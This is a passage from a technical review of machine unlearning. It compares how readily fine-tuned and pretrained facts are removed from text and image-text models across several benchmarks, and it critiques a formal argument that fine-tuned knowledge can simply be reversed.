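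Unlearning methods may do better on TOFU partly because its question-answer pairs contain everything the model learned about an author, in the exact words it learned, while a Wikipedia page or a novel is only one of many sources for a famous subject. If so, a lower score on RWKU could reflect a less complete forget set, even if the knowledge itself were no harder to remove.

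## Direct comparisons in text models

Several studies have run the same unlearning methods on injected and pretrained facts, which removes some of the differences between TOFU and RWKU. Their results conflict. In one study, removing injected facts did less harm to the model's general ability than removing pretrained facts, but often did more harm to neighbouring facts. A second study found almost no difference between the two kinds of fact, and in a third, most methods left more of the injected facts in place. In nearly all of these experiments, the injected and pretrained facts still differ in subject as well as training stage.

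### Damage to other injected facts

Ma and colleagues removed one of TOFU's invented authors at a time from the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Every method they tried hurt the model's knowledge of the other invented authors more than its knowledge from pretraining. With gradient ascent, the ROUGE score fell from 0.98 to 0.64 on the other invented authors, from 0.93 to 0.88 on real authors, and from 0.88 to 0.86 on general facts. The pattern was the same in the smaller Phi-1.5.

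The other invented authors are also near neighbours of the target, with questions in the same style, which could explain the extra damage. To check this, the researchers ran a second experiment with neighbours of both kinds. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on TOFU, which brought its ROUGE score on the dataset to 0.88, and chose 20 invented authors as targets. For the pretrained targets, they had ChatGPT write questions about celebrities from Wikipedia and kept only those that the model answered correctly, which left 20 celebrities. Each target had 20 questions, all of which went into the forget set.

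The targets were removed one at a time, and the results were averaged. The five methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation, NPO with a retain term, and preference optimisation, a form of refusal training that also includes a retain term. The score for each set of questions was the harmonic mean of answer probability, ROUGE, and how often the model preferred a reworded correct answer to five wrong ones.

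All five methods affected other celebrities and the remaining non-target knowledge similarly when the target was a celebrity. When the target was an invented author, gradient difference, KL minimisation and preference optimisation damaged knowledge of the other invented authors more than the remaining non-target knowledge. Ma and colleagues do not report this extra damage for gradient ascent or NPO. They conclude that entities introduced by fine-tuning are more vulnerable during unlearning.

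That conclusion is about facts that should have survived. An injected fact may be easily damaged when other facts are unlearned without being easy to remove, because an imprecise method can damage neighbouring facts long before it removes its target. Fragile neighbours also make injected facts harder to remove cleanly, since more of the facts that should be kept are damaged.

The choice of retain set may explain part of the result. In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues used general-knowledge questions that the model could already answer from pretraining. If they used the same retain set here, it protected knowledge similar to the facts about other celebrities, but nothing similar to the facts about the invented authors. The three methods that did extra damage all have a retain term, and gradient ascent does not. However, NPO also had a retain term, and gradient ascent had hurt the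 invented authors more in the earlier test, so the retain set probably isn't the whole explanation.

Some of the apparent damage is also refusal rather than lost knowledge. In the earlier test on the chat model, preference optimisation cut the ROUGE score on other invented authors from 0.98 to 0.08. Yet the original answers still had an average probability of 0.72, and the model's accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell only from 0.63 to 0.59. The harmonic mean of these three scores fell from 0.83 to 0.19, which looks like a severe loss of knowledge, but the model had probably learned to decline any question that resembled the ones in the forget set.

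### The cost of complete forgetting

A better test of whether injected facts are easier to remove is to make a model forget both kinds equally well and compare how much other knowledge it keeps. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*. They removed knowledge of 30 real people from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, one person at a time. They then fine-tuned the same models on 20 invented authors from TOFU and removed each of those.

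The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning, so both kinds of target started at 100 percent. One test left the target's name out of a description and asked the model to supply it. The other gave the name and asked for a fact, such as a birthplace. The researchers ran both tests after every five passes through the forget material, up to 50 passes, and recorded the results at the first point where both scores reached zero.

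The study compared gradient ascent and NPO with a new method in which the model writes the text it will be trained to forget. The model lists facts about the target as triplets, such as "Harry Potter, studied at, Hogwarts". A copy of the original model checks each triplet and turns it into ten sentences. Training then lowers the probability of the words after the name in those sentences. A second loss does the same for descriptions of the target that the model wrote before unlearning began. The model keeps producing new triplets during training, so the method can catch facts it missed at first.

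The table below shows what percentage of facts about other people the model could still supply and how many points it lost on seven tests of general ability.

| Model and method | Facts about others kept, real targets | Facts about others kept, invented targets | General ability lost, real targets | General ability lost, invented targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, gradient ascent | 12.4 | 67.9 | 17.2 | 2.6 |
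| Mistral, NPO | 31.4 | 61.3 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| Mistral, triplets with gradient ascent | 84.0 | 69.4 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Mistral, triplets with NPO | 84.5 | 83.5 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 20.6 | 4.1 | 14.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama, NPO | 61.1 | 17.4 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama, triplets with gradient ascent | 70.3 | 61.1 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama, triplets with NPO | 76.8 | 70.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

Forgetting was complete in every row except those for plain NPO. On Llama, NPO left in place 19.8 percent of the facts about real targets and 2.3 percent of those about invented ones, so that row understates the damage from fully removing the real targets.

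General ability fell less for invented targets in all eight rows. The results for neighbouring facts were much less consistent. Gradient ascent on Mistral preserved far more of them when the target was invented, but on Llama every method preserved fewer. The triplet method also preserved fewer on Mistral, though with NPO the difference was only one point. This fits what Ma and colleagues found about fragile bystanders. Removing injected facts did little harm to general ability but often did a lot of harm to other injected facts.

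The forget material differed between the two kinds of target. For a real person, gradient ascent and NPO trained on a full Wikipedia article. For a TOFU author, they trained on five short passages assembled from the dataset's answers, so each pass involved much less text. Yamashita and colleagues also increased the step size as unlearning went on. By their formula, a step at pass 50 was about 13 times as large as one at pass 5, so a target that took longer to unlearn also caused more damage per step. Under the triplet method, which doesn't use the articles, the gap in general ability was only two to three points, so much of the larger gap under gradient ascent may come from the articles.

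The results also depended on how completely the forget material covered the target. For real people, the triplets that Llama produced covered only 43 percent of the relevant facts it knew. When the researchers gave it a list of relations to fill in, such as place of birth and occupation, coverage rose to 87 percent. The share of facts about other people that survived rose from 70.3 to 85.7 percent. That increase is larger than the gap between real and invented targets with the same method.

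The kind of answer also affects how easy a fact is to remove. Yamashita and colleagues applied a single step of gradient ascent to text about real people and measured the change in loss on individual words. In both models, the loss on proper nouns rose more than twice as much as the loss on common nouns. Facts could therefore look easier to forget in a test with more names among its answers, whether the model learned them in pretraining or fine-tuning.

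Finally, the researchers left the weights unchanged and instructed the model to act as if it had never known the target. Mistral still supplied 80.4 percent of the facts about real targets but only 18.9 percent of those about invented authors. The figure was the same for other invented authors, whom the instruction did not mention. Llama supplied 86.1 percent of the facts about real targets and 67.4 percent of those about invented authors, whether or not the instruction mentioned them. The injected facts were evidently harder to retrieve under an unfamiliar prompt.

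### When pretrained facts disappear just as easily

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found hardly any gap in *LUNAR*, which teaches a model to respond to forget-set questions as it would to questions it can't or won't answer. They first record the activations at one layer for the forget set and for a reference set, which contains either harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist. The difference between the two averages is the unlearning vector:

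$$r = \bar{a}_{\text{reference}} - \bar{a}_{\text{forget}}.$$

The method then trains one weight matrix to change the layer's output for forget-set text from $a$ to $a + r$ while keeping its output for retained text the same.

They tested the method on two sets of injected facts, TOFU and PISTOL. From TOFU, they removed a single author. PISTOL is a dataset of 20 contracts between invented companies, with 20 questions about each. For pretrained facts, they used common knowledge, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. The table gives ROUGE scores on the forget set, then on the retain set. The scores for pretrained facts come from runs that used harmful requests as the reference set, but using questions about nonexistent things instead gave almost the same results.

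| Model | Pretrained facts | PISTOL | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.000 / 0.981 | 0.007 / 0.922 | 0.109 / 0.898 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.000 / 0.859 | 0.063 / 1.000 | 0.127 / 0.967 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.000 / 0.977 | 0.017 / 0.943 | 0.137 / 0.958 |

The pretrained facts disappeared completely from the models' answers. Retention was also better for pretrained facts on Llama and Qwen, but clearly worse on Gemma.

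The tasks were not equally demanding, however. Shen and colleagues removed the pretrained facts one at a time, while each PISTOL contract or TOFU author came with 20 questions. TOFU's answers are also full sentences, so a refusal that repeats part of the question still scores above zero. The researchers ran no other method on the pretrained facts, so the results can't show whether those facts would have been harder to remove than the invented ones using gradient ascent or NPO.

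A more basic problem is that this test measures refusal, and a model can refuse to state a fact that is still in its weights. Llama-2 models fine-tuned only on the retain set scored 0.341 on the PISTOL forget set and 0.317 on TOFU's, far above the scores after LUNAR. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse questions about either kind of fact, but much weaker evidence on whether both kinds are equally easy to erase. Shen and colleagues tried to recover forgotten answers, for example by skipping the altered layers, but only on PISTOL.

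### A reversal, and what happened after retraining

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite of the expected result in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*. They compared two sets of multiple-choice questions. Random Birthdays covers the birth years of people with randomly generated names, and Years covers when major twentieth-century events took place. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B answered 99.3 percent of the Random Birthdays questions correctly and 63.2 percent of the Years questions. The model could only have scored so high on random birth years if it had been trained on them.

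The researchers tested a new method, KUnBR, and five existing ones, including one that trains the model to choose wrong answers. KUnBR starts with gradient difference, then finds the groups of layers with the largest gradients on the forget set. It places these groups in an untouched copy of the original model and continues unlearning there, so that changes to other layers can't hide knowledge that remains in the selected layers.

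To test whether the facts were gone from the weights, they also retrained each unlearned model on part of the forget set and then asked it about the rest, an attack developed by Deeb and Roger. The birthdays are random, so learning some of them gives no information about the others. Apart from lucky guesses, any correct answers that return must come from knowledge still in the weights. The table shows Llama's accuracy in percent.

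| Method | Birthdays after unlearning | Birthdays after retraining | Years after unlearning | Years after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 23.5 | 87.2 | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| Gradient difference | 64.9 | 80.2 | 25.9 | 68.3 |
| RMU | 36.3 | 88.5 | 24.2 | 68.3 |
| Training on wrong answers | 61.7 | 73.8 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| NPO | 71.3 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 67.7 |
| KUnBR | 36.9 | 43.9 | 25.9 | 36.0 |

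Right after unlearning, the model scored higher on the invented birthdays than on the real events with five of the six methods. It had also scored much higher on the birthdays before unlearning, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. After gradient difference, the model kept 54 percent of its above-chance accuracy on the birthdays and only about 2 percent on the real events. A second model, Zephyr-7B, also scored higher on the birthdays after all five methods that had results for both sets.

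Damage to the model accounts for some of this reversal. Guo and colleagues measured general ability with the tests that RWKU uses, although they did not try to remove any of RWKU's famous people. After NPO, the reasoning score was 39.8 when the target was birthdays and 0.0 when it was Years. After training on wrong answers, the scores were 39.5 and 1.6. Both methods removed the real dates, but the model also lost its ability to reason, so the low scores on Years don't show that the dates were easy to forget. Gradient difference left reasoning intact in both cases, but the factual knowledge score was lower after Years (42.6) than after birthdays (55.7). With RMU, factual knowledge was lower after birthdays (40.5) than after Years (56.4).

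After retraining, Llama's accuracy on Years rose above its original 63.2 percent with four of the five existing methods, while its accuracy on birthdays remained 11 to 26 points below its original level with all five. The contrast was greater on Zephyr. Its accuracy on birthdays had started at 96.1 percent and recovered only to between 46.5 and 55.4 percent, while its accuracy on Years returned to at least the original 56.3 percent with every existing method. By this measure, unlearning had removed more of the injected facts, even though the model could answer more questions about them beforehand.

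The recovery test is an imperfect comparison too. Some scores on Years rose above their starting level, so retraining must have done more than restore what the model knew before. It may have improved the model's general ability to date events, which could not help with random birthdays. The two sets also differ in how strongly the model knew the answers initially. These results still weaken any simple claim that injected facts are harder to remove, because which kind appears harder depends on whether the researcher tests the model before or after retraining.

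### Real and invented people taught in the same run

LUME comes closer to isolating the effect of a real subject because its real and invented biographies went through the same fine-tuning, although the model had also seen the real ones in pretraining. Ramakrishna and colleagues tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and NPO on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, with ten passes through the data and the same settings for all three tasks. In one test the model had to continue a document, and in the other it had to answer a question about the document.

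Gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimisation all drove both scores to zero on every task. NPO was slower, but its scores were also heading towards zero. Performance on the retain sets fell sharply too, although it later began to recover with gradient difference. Because nearly every method destroyed both kinds of knowledge, the final scores don't show which kind was easier to remove, and only the speed of the decline can be compared. Ramakrishna and colleagues take the variation between tasks to mean that some were harder than others, but in their discussion they don't rank the tasks or attribute the variation to whether the people were real.

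The questions would make such a ranking hard to interpret. Each invented person has five template questions asking for private details such as a telephone number or a date of birth. For the real people, a language model wrote one question per biography. An answer counts as correct only if it matches exactly, so a telephone number with one wrong digit scores zero. Slight damage could therefore make an invented person look completely forgotten. Ramakrishna and colleagues tested privacy with an attack like the one in MUSE, but only on the real biographies.

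Chew and colleagues matched their pairs of subjects more closely than any of these text studies did and found that fine-tuned knowledge collapsed faster than pretrained knowledge, but their models take images as well as text.

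## Direct comparisons in models that read images and text

Some language models can answer questions about photographs. A vision encoder turns the photograph into a list of numbers, a small network called the projector converts those numbers into the form that the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUnlearner*, express this as

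$$\text{answer} = \mathcal{L}\left(\mathcal{W}(\mathcal{V}(\text{image})),\ \text{question}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the encoder, $\mathcal{W}$ the projector and $\mathcal{L}$ the language model. A user can therefore reach a fact about a person either by typing the person's name or by showing the person's face, and an unlearning method may block only one of these routes.

Two studies have compared injected and pretrained knowledge in models that read images and text. In one, removing pretrained knowledge damaged the model far more than removing injected knowledge did. In the other, pretrained knowledge took longer to remove. Both results suggest that pretrained knowledge is harder to unlearn, but neither study shows how much of the difference comes from the knowledge itself.

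### Why researchers invent the faces

Most unlearning benchmarks for these models follow TOFU and use people who don't exist. In *CLEAR*, Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) gave faces to TOFU's 200 invented authors. They generated 2,000 artificial faces, matched one to each author by age, gender and ethnicity, and used a second image generator to show that face in different scenes. This produced 3,770 captioned images to go with TOFU's 4,000 question-answer pairs.

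Dontsov and colleagues invented the faces partly to avoid the privacy and ethical problems of using real people's photographs. As in TOFU, inventing the targets also ensured that a model could have learned them only from the benchmark, and it allowed a reference model to be trained with little compute. They predict that real faces will be harder to remove, because existing methods already struggle with artificial ones. This prediction is reasonable, but they did not try to remove any real faces.

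In *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write a profile for each of 500 artificial faces. One of the invented people is Lena Forsberg, an environmental scientist in Oslo with a cat named Saffron. Each person has at least 14 questions, half with a photograph and half in text only. MLLMU-Bench also includes 153 real celebrities, but only to check what a model keeps after unlearning. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) still uses the celebrities only for this check.

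The models don't always learn the invented people well. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model correctly answered only about 52 percent of the multiple-choice questions about the people it would later be made to forget, and correctly filled in about 26 percent of the blanks. Its multiple-choice accuracy on the celebrities was also about 52 percent.

The celebrity questions allow a limited comparison of how well the two kinds of knowledge are retained when neither is the target. When Liu and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 15 percent of the invented people, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 51.9 to 40.9 on the targets, from 48.1 to 40.4 on the other invented people, and from 51.8 to 40.4 on the celebrities. The drop on the celebrities was larger than on the other invented people and at least as large as on the targets. Gradient difference, KL minimisation and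 NPO also reduced accuracy more on the celebrities than on the other invented people.

This seems to contradict the finding by Ma and colleagues that other injected facts suffer most. However, with all four methods, ROUGE scores in the same experiment fell more on the invented people than on the celebrities. Fine-tuning had taught the model how to word its answers about the invented people, so the lower scores may reflect the loss of that wording. The choice of measure therefore partly determines which kind of bystander looks more fragile.

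### Fifty invented people and twenty celebrities

*PULSE* made the celebrities in MLLMU-Bench targets for unlearning, along with the benchmark's invented people. The researchers used the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. For injected knowledge, they fine-tuned the model on 100 invented people, then tried to remove 50 and keep the other 50. For pretrained knowledge, they chose 45 celebrities the model already answered questions about accurately, and tried to remove 20 and keep 25. There were ten questions about each person, five with a photograph and five without.

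They tested gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO. They measured general ability with MMBench, a test of skills such as recognising objects and reading charts.

All three methods lowered accuracy on the targets in both groups. Removing the invented people lowered the model's MMBench score by at most about 10 percent of its original value, but removing the celebrities lowered it by over 90 percent. Accuracy on the people the model was supposed to keep also fell sharply.

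The researchers suggest that pretraining links a celebrity to many other things the model has learned, so a method can't easily remove the celebrity alone. That could explain why a model would forget an actor's films or spouse, but it is less convincing as an explanation for why it would lose the ability to recognise objects and read charts. A loss of over 90 percent looks more like the general collapse that gradient ascent can cause when it runs for too long.

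Another experiment in the same study shows that removing injected knowledge can also ruin the model. The researchers removed the 50 invented people in five groups of ten instead of all at once. General ability fell with each round and was almost completely gone by the end. The model had learned all 50 people in fine-tuning, so the change in unlearning procedure was enough to turn a small loss into a nearly total one.

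They report using LoRA to fine-tune and unlearn the invented people, both in a single step and in five rounds, but don't say whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning to remove the celebrities. Jin and colleagues found that full fine-tuning damaged neighbouring facts more than LoRA did, so using different methods for the two groups could have widened the gap.

The choice of which parts of the model to update also matters. In a side experiment, the researchers ran gradient ascent once on both the projector and the language model, and once on the language model alone. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the MMBench score in the last column.

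| Parts updated | Targets, with photo | Targets, text only | Others, with photo | Others, text only | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 78.0 | 76.8 | 70.0 | 76.8 | 75.1 |
| Projector and language model | 9.6 | 35.2 | 14.8 | 29.2 | 71.1 |
| Language model only | 24.8 | 33.2 | 29.2 | 34.4 | 48.8 |

The side experiment must have used the invented people, because the accuracy scores on the targets are all multiples of 0.4. That fits a test with 250 questions of each type, or five for each of 50 people. With 20 celebrities, there would have been 100 questions of each type, and every score would have been a whole number.

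The model lost about 5 percent of its MMBench score when the projector could change and 35 percent when it could not, even though it forgot less about the targets' photographs in the second case. The 35 percent loss is well above the maximum of about 10 percent in the main experiment on invented people. If the researchers froze the projector when they removed the celebrities, this alone could account for a good part of the damage, but not all of it, since 35 percent is far below 90.

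The table also shows that the removal of facts about invented people was imprecise. On text questions, the model kept less about the other invented people (29.2 percent) than about the targets (35.2 percent). Several of the text experiments also damaged other injected facts, and a high MMBench score can hide this damage.

The number of targets probably doesn't explain the gap, because removing more people usually does more harm and the celebrity group was smaller. The choice of celebrities may have contributed, since the researchers picked the ones the model knew best. The step size and the length of training could matter even more, and Chew and colleagues mark PULSE's method for choosing such settings as "not listed". Removing pretrained knowledge did much more harm in this experiment, but the figures of 10 and 90 percent are poor estimates of how much the source of the knowledge matters.

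### Matched faces and landmarks

Chew and colleagues made a closer comparison with their own benchmark, GEMMU. The part of it on real facts covers 139 people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models had already learned about. For each one, the researchers use five images for unlearning and test the model on ten others with reworded questions, so a model can't pass just by failing to recognise the first five.

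GEMMU's injected knowledge covers 40 invented people from CLEAR and 40 invented landmarks with generated images. The landmarks include the Opal Tower in Sydney and Scarlet Whispers Abbey, supposedly completed in the 11th century. The researchers fine-tuned the models on these people and landmarks. They could then use similar kinds of questions to compare real people with invented ones, and real landmarks with invented ones.

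They ran the comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, and used LoRA for all the fine-tuning and unlearning. This removes one of the main doubts about PULSE. They note that full fine-tuning might behave differently but would have taken much more computing power.

The main result is a set of curves showing how much the model still knows about the targets after each pass through the forget set. With NPO, performance on the invented people and landmarks fell sharply within the first pass, while performance on the real ones fell much more slowly. Both models showed the same pattern. It appeared with landmarks as well as people, so it can't come only from something peculiar to faces.

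The gap was smaller when the researchers averaged the results of eight methods. They explain that some methods removed almost no knowledge and others destroyed the model. A method that leaves both kinds of knowledge intact, or wipes out both, won't show a gap, so including such methods makes the average gap smaller than the gap for methods that work. But NPO's gap may also be unusually large. The published average doesn't show how many of the other seven methods would have a gap individually.

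NPO also did not unlearn precisely in this study. On held-out images of real subjects, it reduced Qwen's fill-in-the-blank accuracy from 82.6 to 22.1 percent for the targets and from 76.4 to 19.5 percent for subjects the model should have remembered. On LLaVA, it hardly affected multiple-choice accuracy on the real targets, which fell from 74.9 to 72.1 percent. Real knowledge therefore declined slowly on LLaVA partly because NPO wasn't working very well.

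#### What the shared settings do

Chew and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for the real and invented subjects. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the step size. Keeping them the same shows whether the same procedure lowers performance faster on injected knowledge, but it doesn't establish that injected knowledge is easier to remove.

The reason is easiest to see with plain gradient ascent. If the step size is $\lambda$ and each step is small, one step raises the loss on the forget set by about

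$$\lambda\,\|\nabla_\theta L_F\|^2.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L_F$ depends on the model and the forget set, so the same step size can have very different effects on two sets of facts. A step size that gradually removes one set may quickly erase the other, along with much else. To compare the side effects of unlearning, researchers would have to tune the settings separately for each kind of knowledge until the amount of forgetting matched, then measure what the model had kept. The curves show only performance on the target facts, so they would also fall steeply if the model had collapsed.

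The researchers also tuned each method's settings on the real subjects, choosing those that best balanced forgetting and retention, then reused them for the invented subjects. The step size may have been larger than necessary for the invented subjects. Chew and colleagues themselves warn that shared settings can reverse a comparison between two unlearning methods, and the same could happen when comparing two kinds of knowledge.

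Some evidence suggests that this is a real risk with CLEAR, the source of GEMMU's invented people. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even minor changes to the step size or batch size on CLEAR often made the model collapse completely. In the original CLEAR experiments, NPO reduced the combined score on the targets from 0.35 to 0.11, but it also reduced the score on the invented people who were meant to be kept from 0.51 to 0.14. The score on real faces and everyday images fell only from 0.48 to 0.46. If something similar happened in GEMMU, the first pass may have removed most of the invented people, including those who were not targets.

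Other settings can produce the opposite result. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 60 invented people, each with 24 images and a set of personal records. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on direct questions about the five target people from 8.1 to 98.6 percent. After unlearning, the score was still 91.9 percent with gradient ascent and 97.1 percent with NPO. The model kept at least 99 percent of its knowledge of the other people, so these methods had hardly changed the model.

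The same model forgot invented people within one pass in GEMMU. The two experiments used different data and may have used very different amounts of unlearning, so they don't contradict each other. But they show that injected knowledge doesn't always collapse quickly under NPO. How fast it declines depends on the settings as well as the knowledge.

GEMMU also does not separate the effect of a subject being real from the effect of the training stage. As in PULSE, the model learned about all the invented subjects in fine-tuning and all the real ones in pretraining. Adding a third group of real but obscure people whom the model learned about only in fine-tuning would help to separate the two effects. All the runs also used a single random seed, so we can't tell how much the curves would vary across repeated runs.

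### Forgetting a face and forgetting the facts

A model that can no longer name the person in a photograph will fail every question that depends on the photograph, but it may still answer the same questions when given the person's name instead. Chew and colleagues call this removing an association, because the method has cut the link between the face and the facts. If the model fails with both the photograph and the name, they call it removing the concept.

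For Huo and colleagues, cutting the link is the whole aim. They want the model to stop recognising the person but keep what its language model knows about them. Their method, MMUnlearner, selects the weights that matter more for the target images than for everything it should preserve. It updates weight $i$ against the target only if

$$\frac{\left(\partial L_{\text{target}} / \partial \theta_i\right)^2}{\left(\partial L_{\text{preserve}} / \partial \theta_i\right)^2} \ge 1.$$

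The preserved material includes text questions about the target as well as questions about other people. On MLLMU-Bench, unlearning with this material preserved reduced LLaVA's accuracy on image questions about the targets from 45.8 to 31.2 percent, while accuracy on text questions fell only from 38.4 to 34.2 percent. In one example, when shown an image of Anika Graves, an invented architect, the model called her a marine biologist, but it still gave her correct birth year when asked about her by name. After gradient ascent or NPO, the model recognised the architect in the image but gave the wrong birth year in answer to the text question.

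PULSE aims for a model that reveals nothing about the person in either case. By that standard, MMUnlearner's successful result would be a failure. PULSE's standard is closer to what a person asking for erasure would probably want, since after MMUnlearner's unlearning, anyone who knows the person's name could still ask the model for the facts.

In GEMMU, the methods differed in what they removed. The table shows the percentage of its original performance on real targets that the model lost, measured on test images and questions that were not in the unlearning data. SCRUB trains the model's outputs to diverge from those of a frozen copy of the model on the forget set and to match them on the retain set.

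| Method | LLaVA, with photo | LLaVA, text only | Qwen, with photo | Qwen, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 95.3 | 12.8 | 96.2 | 1.9 |
| SCRUB | 77.3 | 15.2 | 97.5 | 58.5 |
| Gradient difference | 92.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 86.1 |
| NPO | 16.4 | 34.2 | 56.1 | 46.2 |

In the clearest case, RMU removed nearly all of Qwen's ability to answer questions about the photographs but almost none of its ability to answer questions in text. On a test that used only photographs, RMU would have scored slightly better than gradient difference, even though anyone could still get the facts by typing a name.

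GEMMU's forgetting curves come entirely from questions with photographs, so the steep fall for invented subjects could mean that the model lost the facts, or only that it stopped recognising the pictures. An invented face may be weakly linked to its name because the model has seen it only in a small set of generated images, whereas a famous face has probably appeared next to its name many times in pretraining. If so, the curves would show that new faces are easier to disconnect from their names, but would show little about how easily a model forgets a birthplace or occupation.

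The table makes this less likely for NPO, which also removed a good deal of text knowledge about the real subjects. But it covers only real subjects, and results on invented people vary. In the PULSE side experiment, gradient ascent reduced accuracy much more on image questions than on text questions. Huo and colleagues found the opposite on MLLMU-Bench, where gradient ascent lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 2.6 points on image questions and 5.9 on text questions, even though they trained it only on image questions. They also allowed the vision encoder to change and used a smaller model. GEMMU's curves would be easier to interpret with a matching set for text questions.

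The same distinction complicates the results in PULSE, which suggests that updating the projector gives the method an easy way to break the link between image and knowledge. This would explain why general ability survived so much better when the projector was updated. If so, the injected group lost little general ability partly because the model stopped recognising the invented people, without fully losing the facts about them. The text scores only partly support this. They fell by more than half, so the method did more than break the link, but the model could still answer about a third of the text questions.

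A model may be able to identify a person from more than a face or a name. Sun and colleagues also tested fingerprints, partly hidden documents and relationships with other people. On the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a form of MMUnlearner that changed only the language model reduced direct recall about the targets from 98.6 to 44.8 percent and left it at 93.7 percent for everyone else. But the model's score for piecing together a target's identity and relationships from several clues rose from 71.1 to 75.6 percent. It had scored 24.4 percent on the same questions before the facts about these people were injected, so after unlearning it could still use what it had learned to work out who they were.

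## The argument that fine-tuning can simply be reversed

Alongside their experiments, Chew and colleagues give a mathematical argument that injected facts should be easier to remove than pretrained ones. A model with injected facts has an earlier version that never learned them, so undoing the fine-tuning removes them. No such version exists for pretrained facts, and removing them means moving the weights away from values that work well for everything else. Their Proposition 1 expresses this as a difference in retention cost, which can be zero for injected facts but must be positive for pretrained ones.

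The proof is valid, but its assumptions are strong, and its conclusion that reversal does no damage does not apply to a test like TOFU, where the model should keep most of the injected facts.

### The proposition and its proof

Let $s_{\text{target}}(\theta)$ be a score for how well a model with weights $\theta$ knows the target, and $s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta)$ a score for the knowledge it should keep. Both could be the average log-probability of the correct answers. Forgetting succeeds when the target score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. If $\theta_0$ is the original pretrained model and $\theta_u$ is the model after unlearning, the retention cost is

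$$C = s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_0) - s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_u).$$

For injected facts, fine-tuning adds an update $\Delta_{\text{ft}}$ to the original weights, giving $\theta_{\text{ft}} = \theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{ft}}$. The original model did not know the target, so

$$s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) \le \tau < s_{\text{target}}(\theta_{\text{ft}}).$$

Subtracting the update gives $\theta_u = \theta_0$. This model meets the forgetting criterion, and it shows no drop in retention because $\theta_0$ is the baseline for measuring that drop.

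For pretrained facts, $\theta_0$ already knows the target. Its score has to fall by at least $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau$, which is greater than zero. Unlearning changes the weights by $\delta$, and $\|\delta\|$ is the size of that change. Chew and colleagues make three assumptions about models close to $\theta_0$:

- **The target score changes at a limited rate.** For some constant $K > 0$, any two nearby models satisfy $|s_{\text{target}}(\theta) - s_{\text{target}}(\theta')| \le K\|\theta - \theta'\|$.
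- **The other knowledge is already near its best.** The slope of its score at $\theta_0$, written $g$, is at most a small number $\varepsilon_0$, so $\|g\| \le \varepsilon_0$.
- **Every change in the weights carries a penalty.** For some constant $\mu > 0$,

$$C \ge \frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|^2 - g \cdot \delta.$$

The slope predicts that the held-out score will change by $g \cdot \delta$. The actual change must fall short of that prediction by at least $\mu\|\delta\|^2/2$. Chew and colleagues also require $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/(2K)$, which ensures that this shortfall outweighs any gain from the slope.

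The proof has three steps. The first finds how far the weights have to move. The target score must fall by $\gamma$, and it can fall by at most $K$ per unit of distance, so

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

The second step finds the cost of moving that far. The slope can raise the held-out score by at most $\varepsilon_0\|\delta\|$, so the third assumption gives

$$C \ge \frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|^2 - \varepsilon_0\|\delta\| = \|\delta\|\left(\frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\| - \varepsilon_0\right).$$

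The last step replaces $\|\delta\|$ with its minimum, $\gamma/K$, in both places. The extra condition keeps the bracket positive, so

$$C \ge \frac{\mu}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma}{K}\right)^2 - \varepsilon_0\,\frac{\gamma}{K} > 0.$$

Suppose $K = 2$, $\mu = 0.5$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 1$. The weights must move by at least 0.5. The penalty at that distance is 0.0625 and the largest possible gain is 0.025, so the net harm to retention is at least 0.0375. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the minimum distance is 0.25, the penalty is about 0.0156 and the gain is 0.0125, so the net harm is about 0.003.

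Halving the amount to be forgotten therefore cuts the minimum cost to a twelfth. The required distance and the possible gain are both proportional to $\gamma$, but the penalty grows with the square of the distance. With these constants, the penalty equals the gain at $\gamma = 0.4$, and below that value the proposition does not guarantee any cost.

### What the assumptions build in

The proof depends mostly on the third assumption, which Chew and colleagues introduce as a formal version of the intuition that pretrained knowledge is entangled with other useful knowledge. The proof therefore assumes the entanglement it is supposed to explain. The researchers concede that the assumption is strong and that the result is conditional, and they don't estimate $K$, $\mu$ or $\varepsilon_0$ for a real model.

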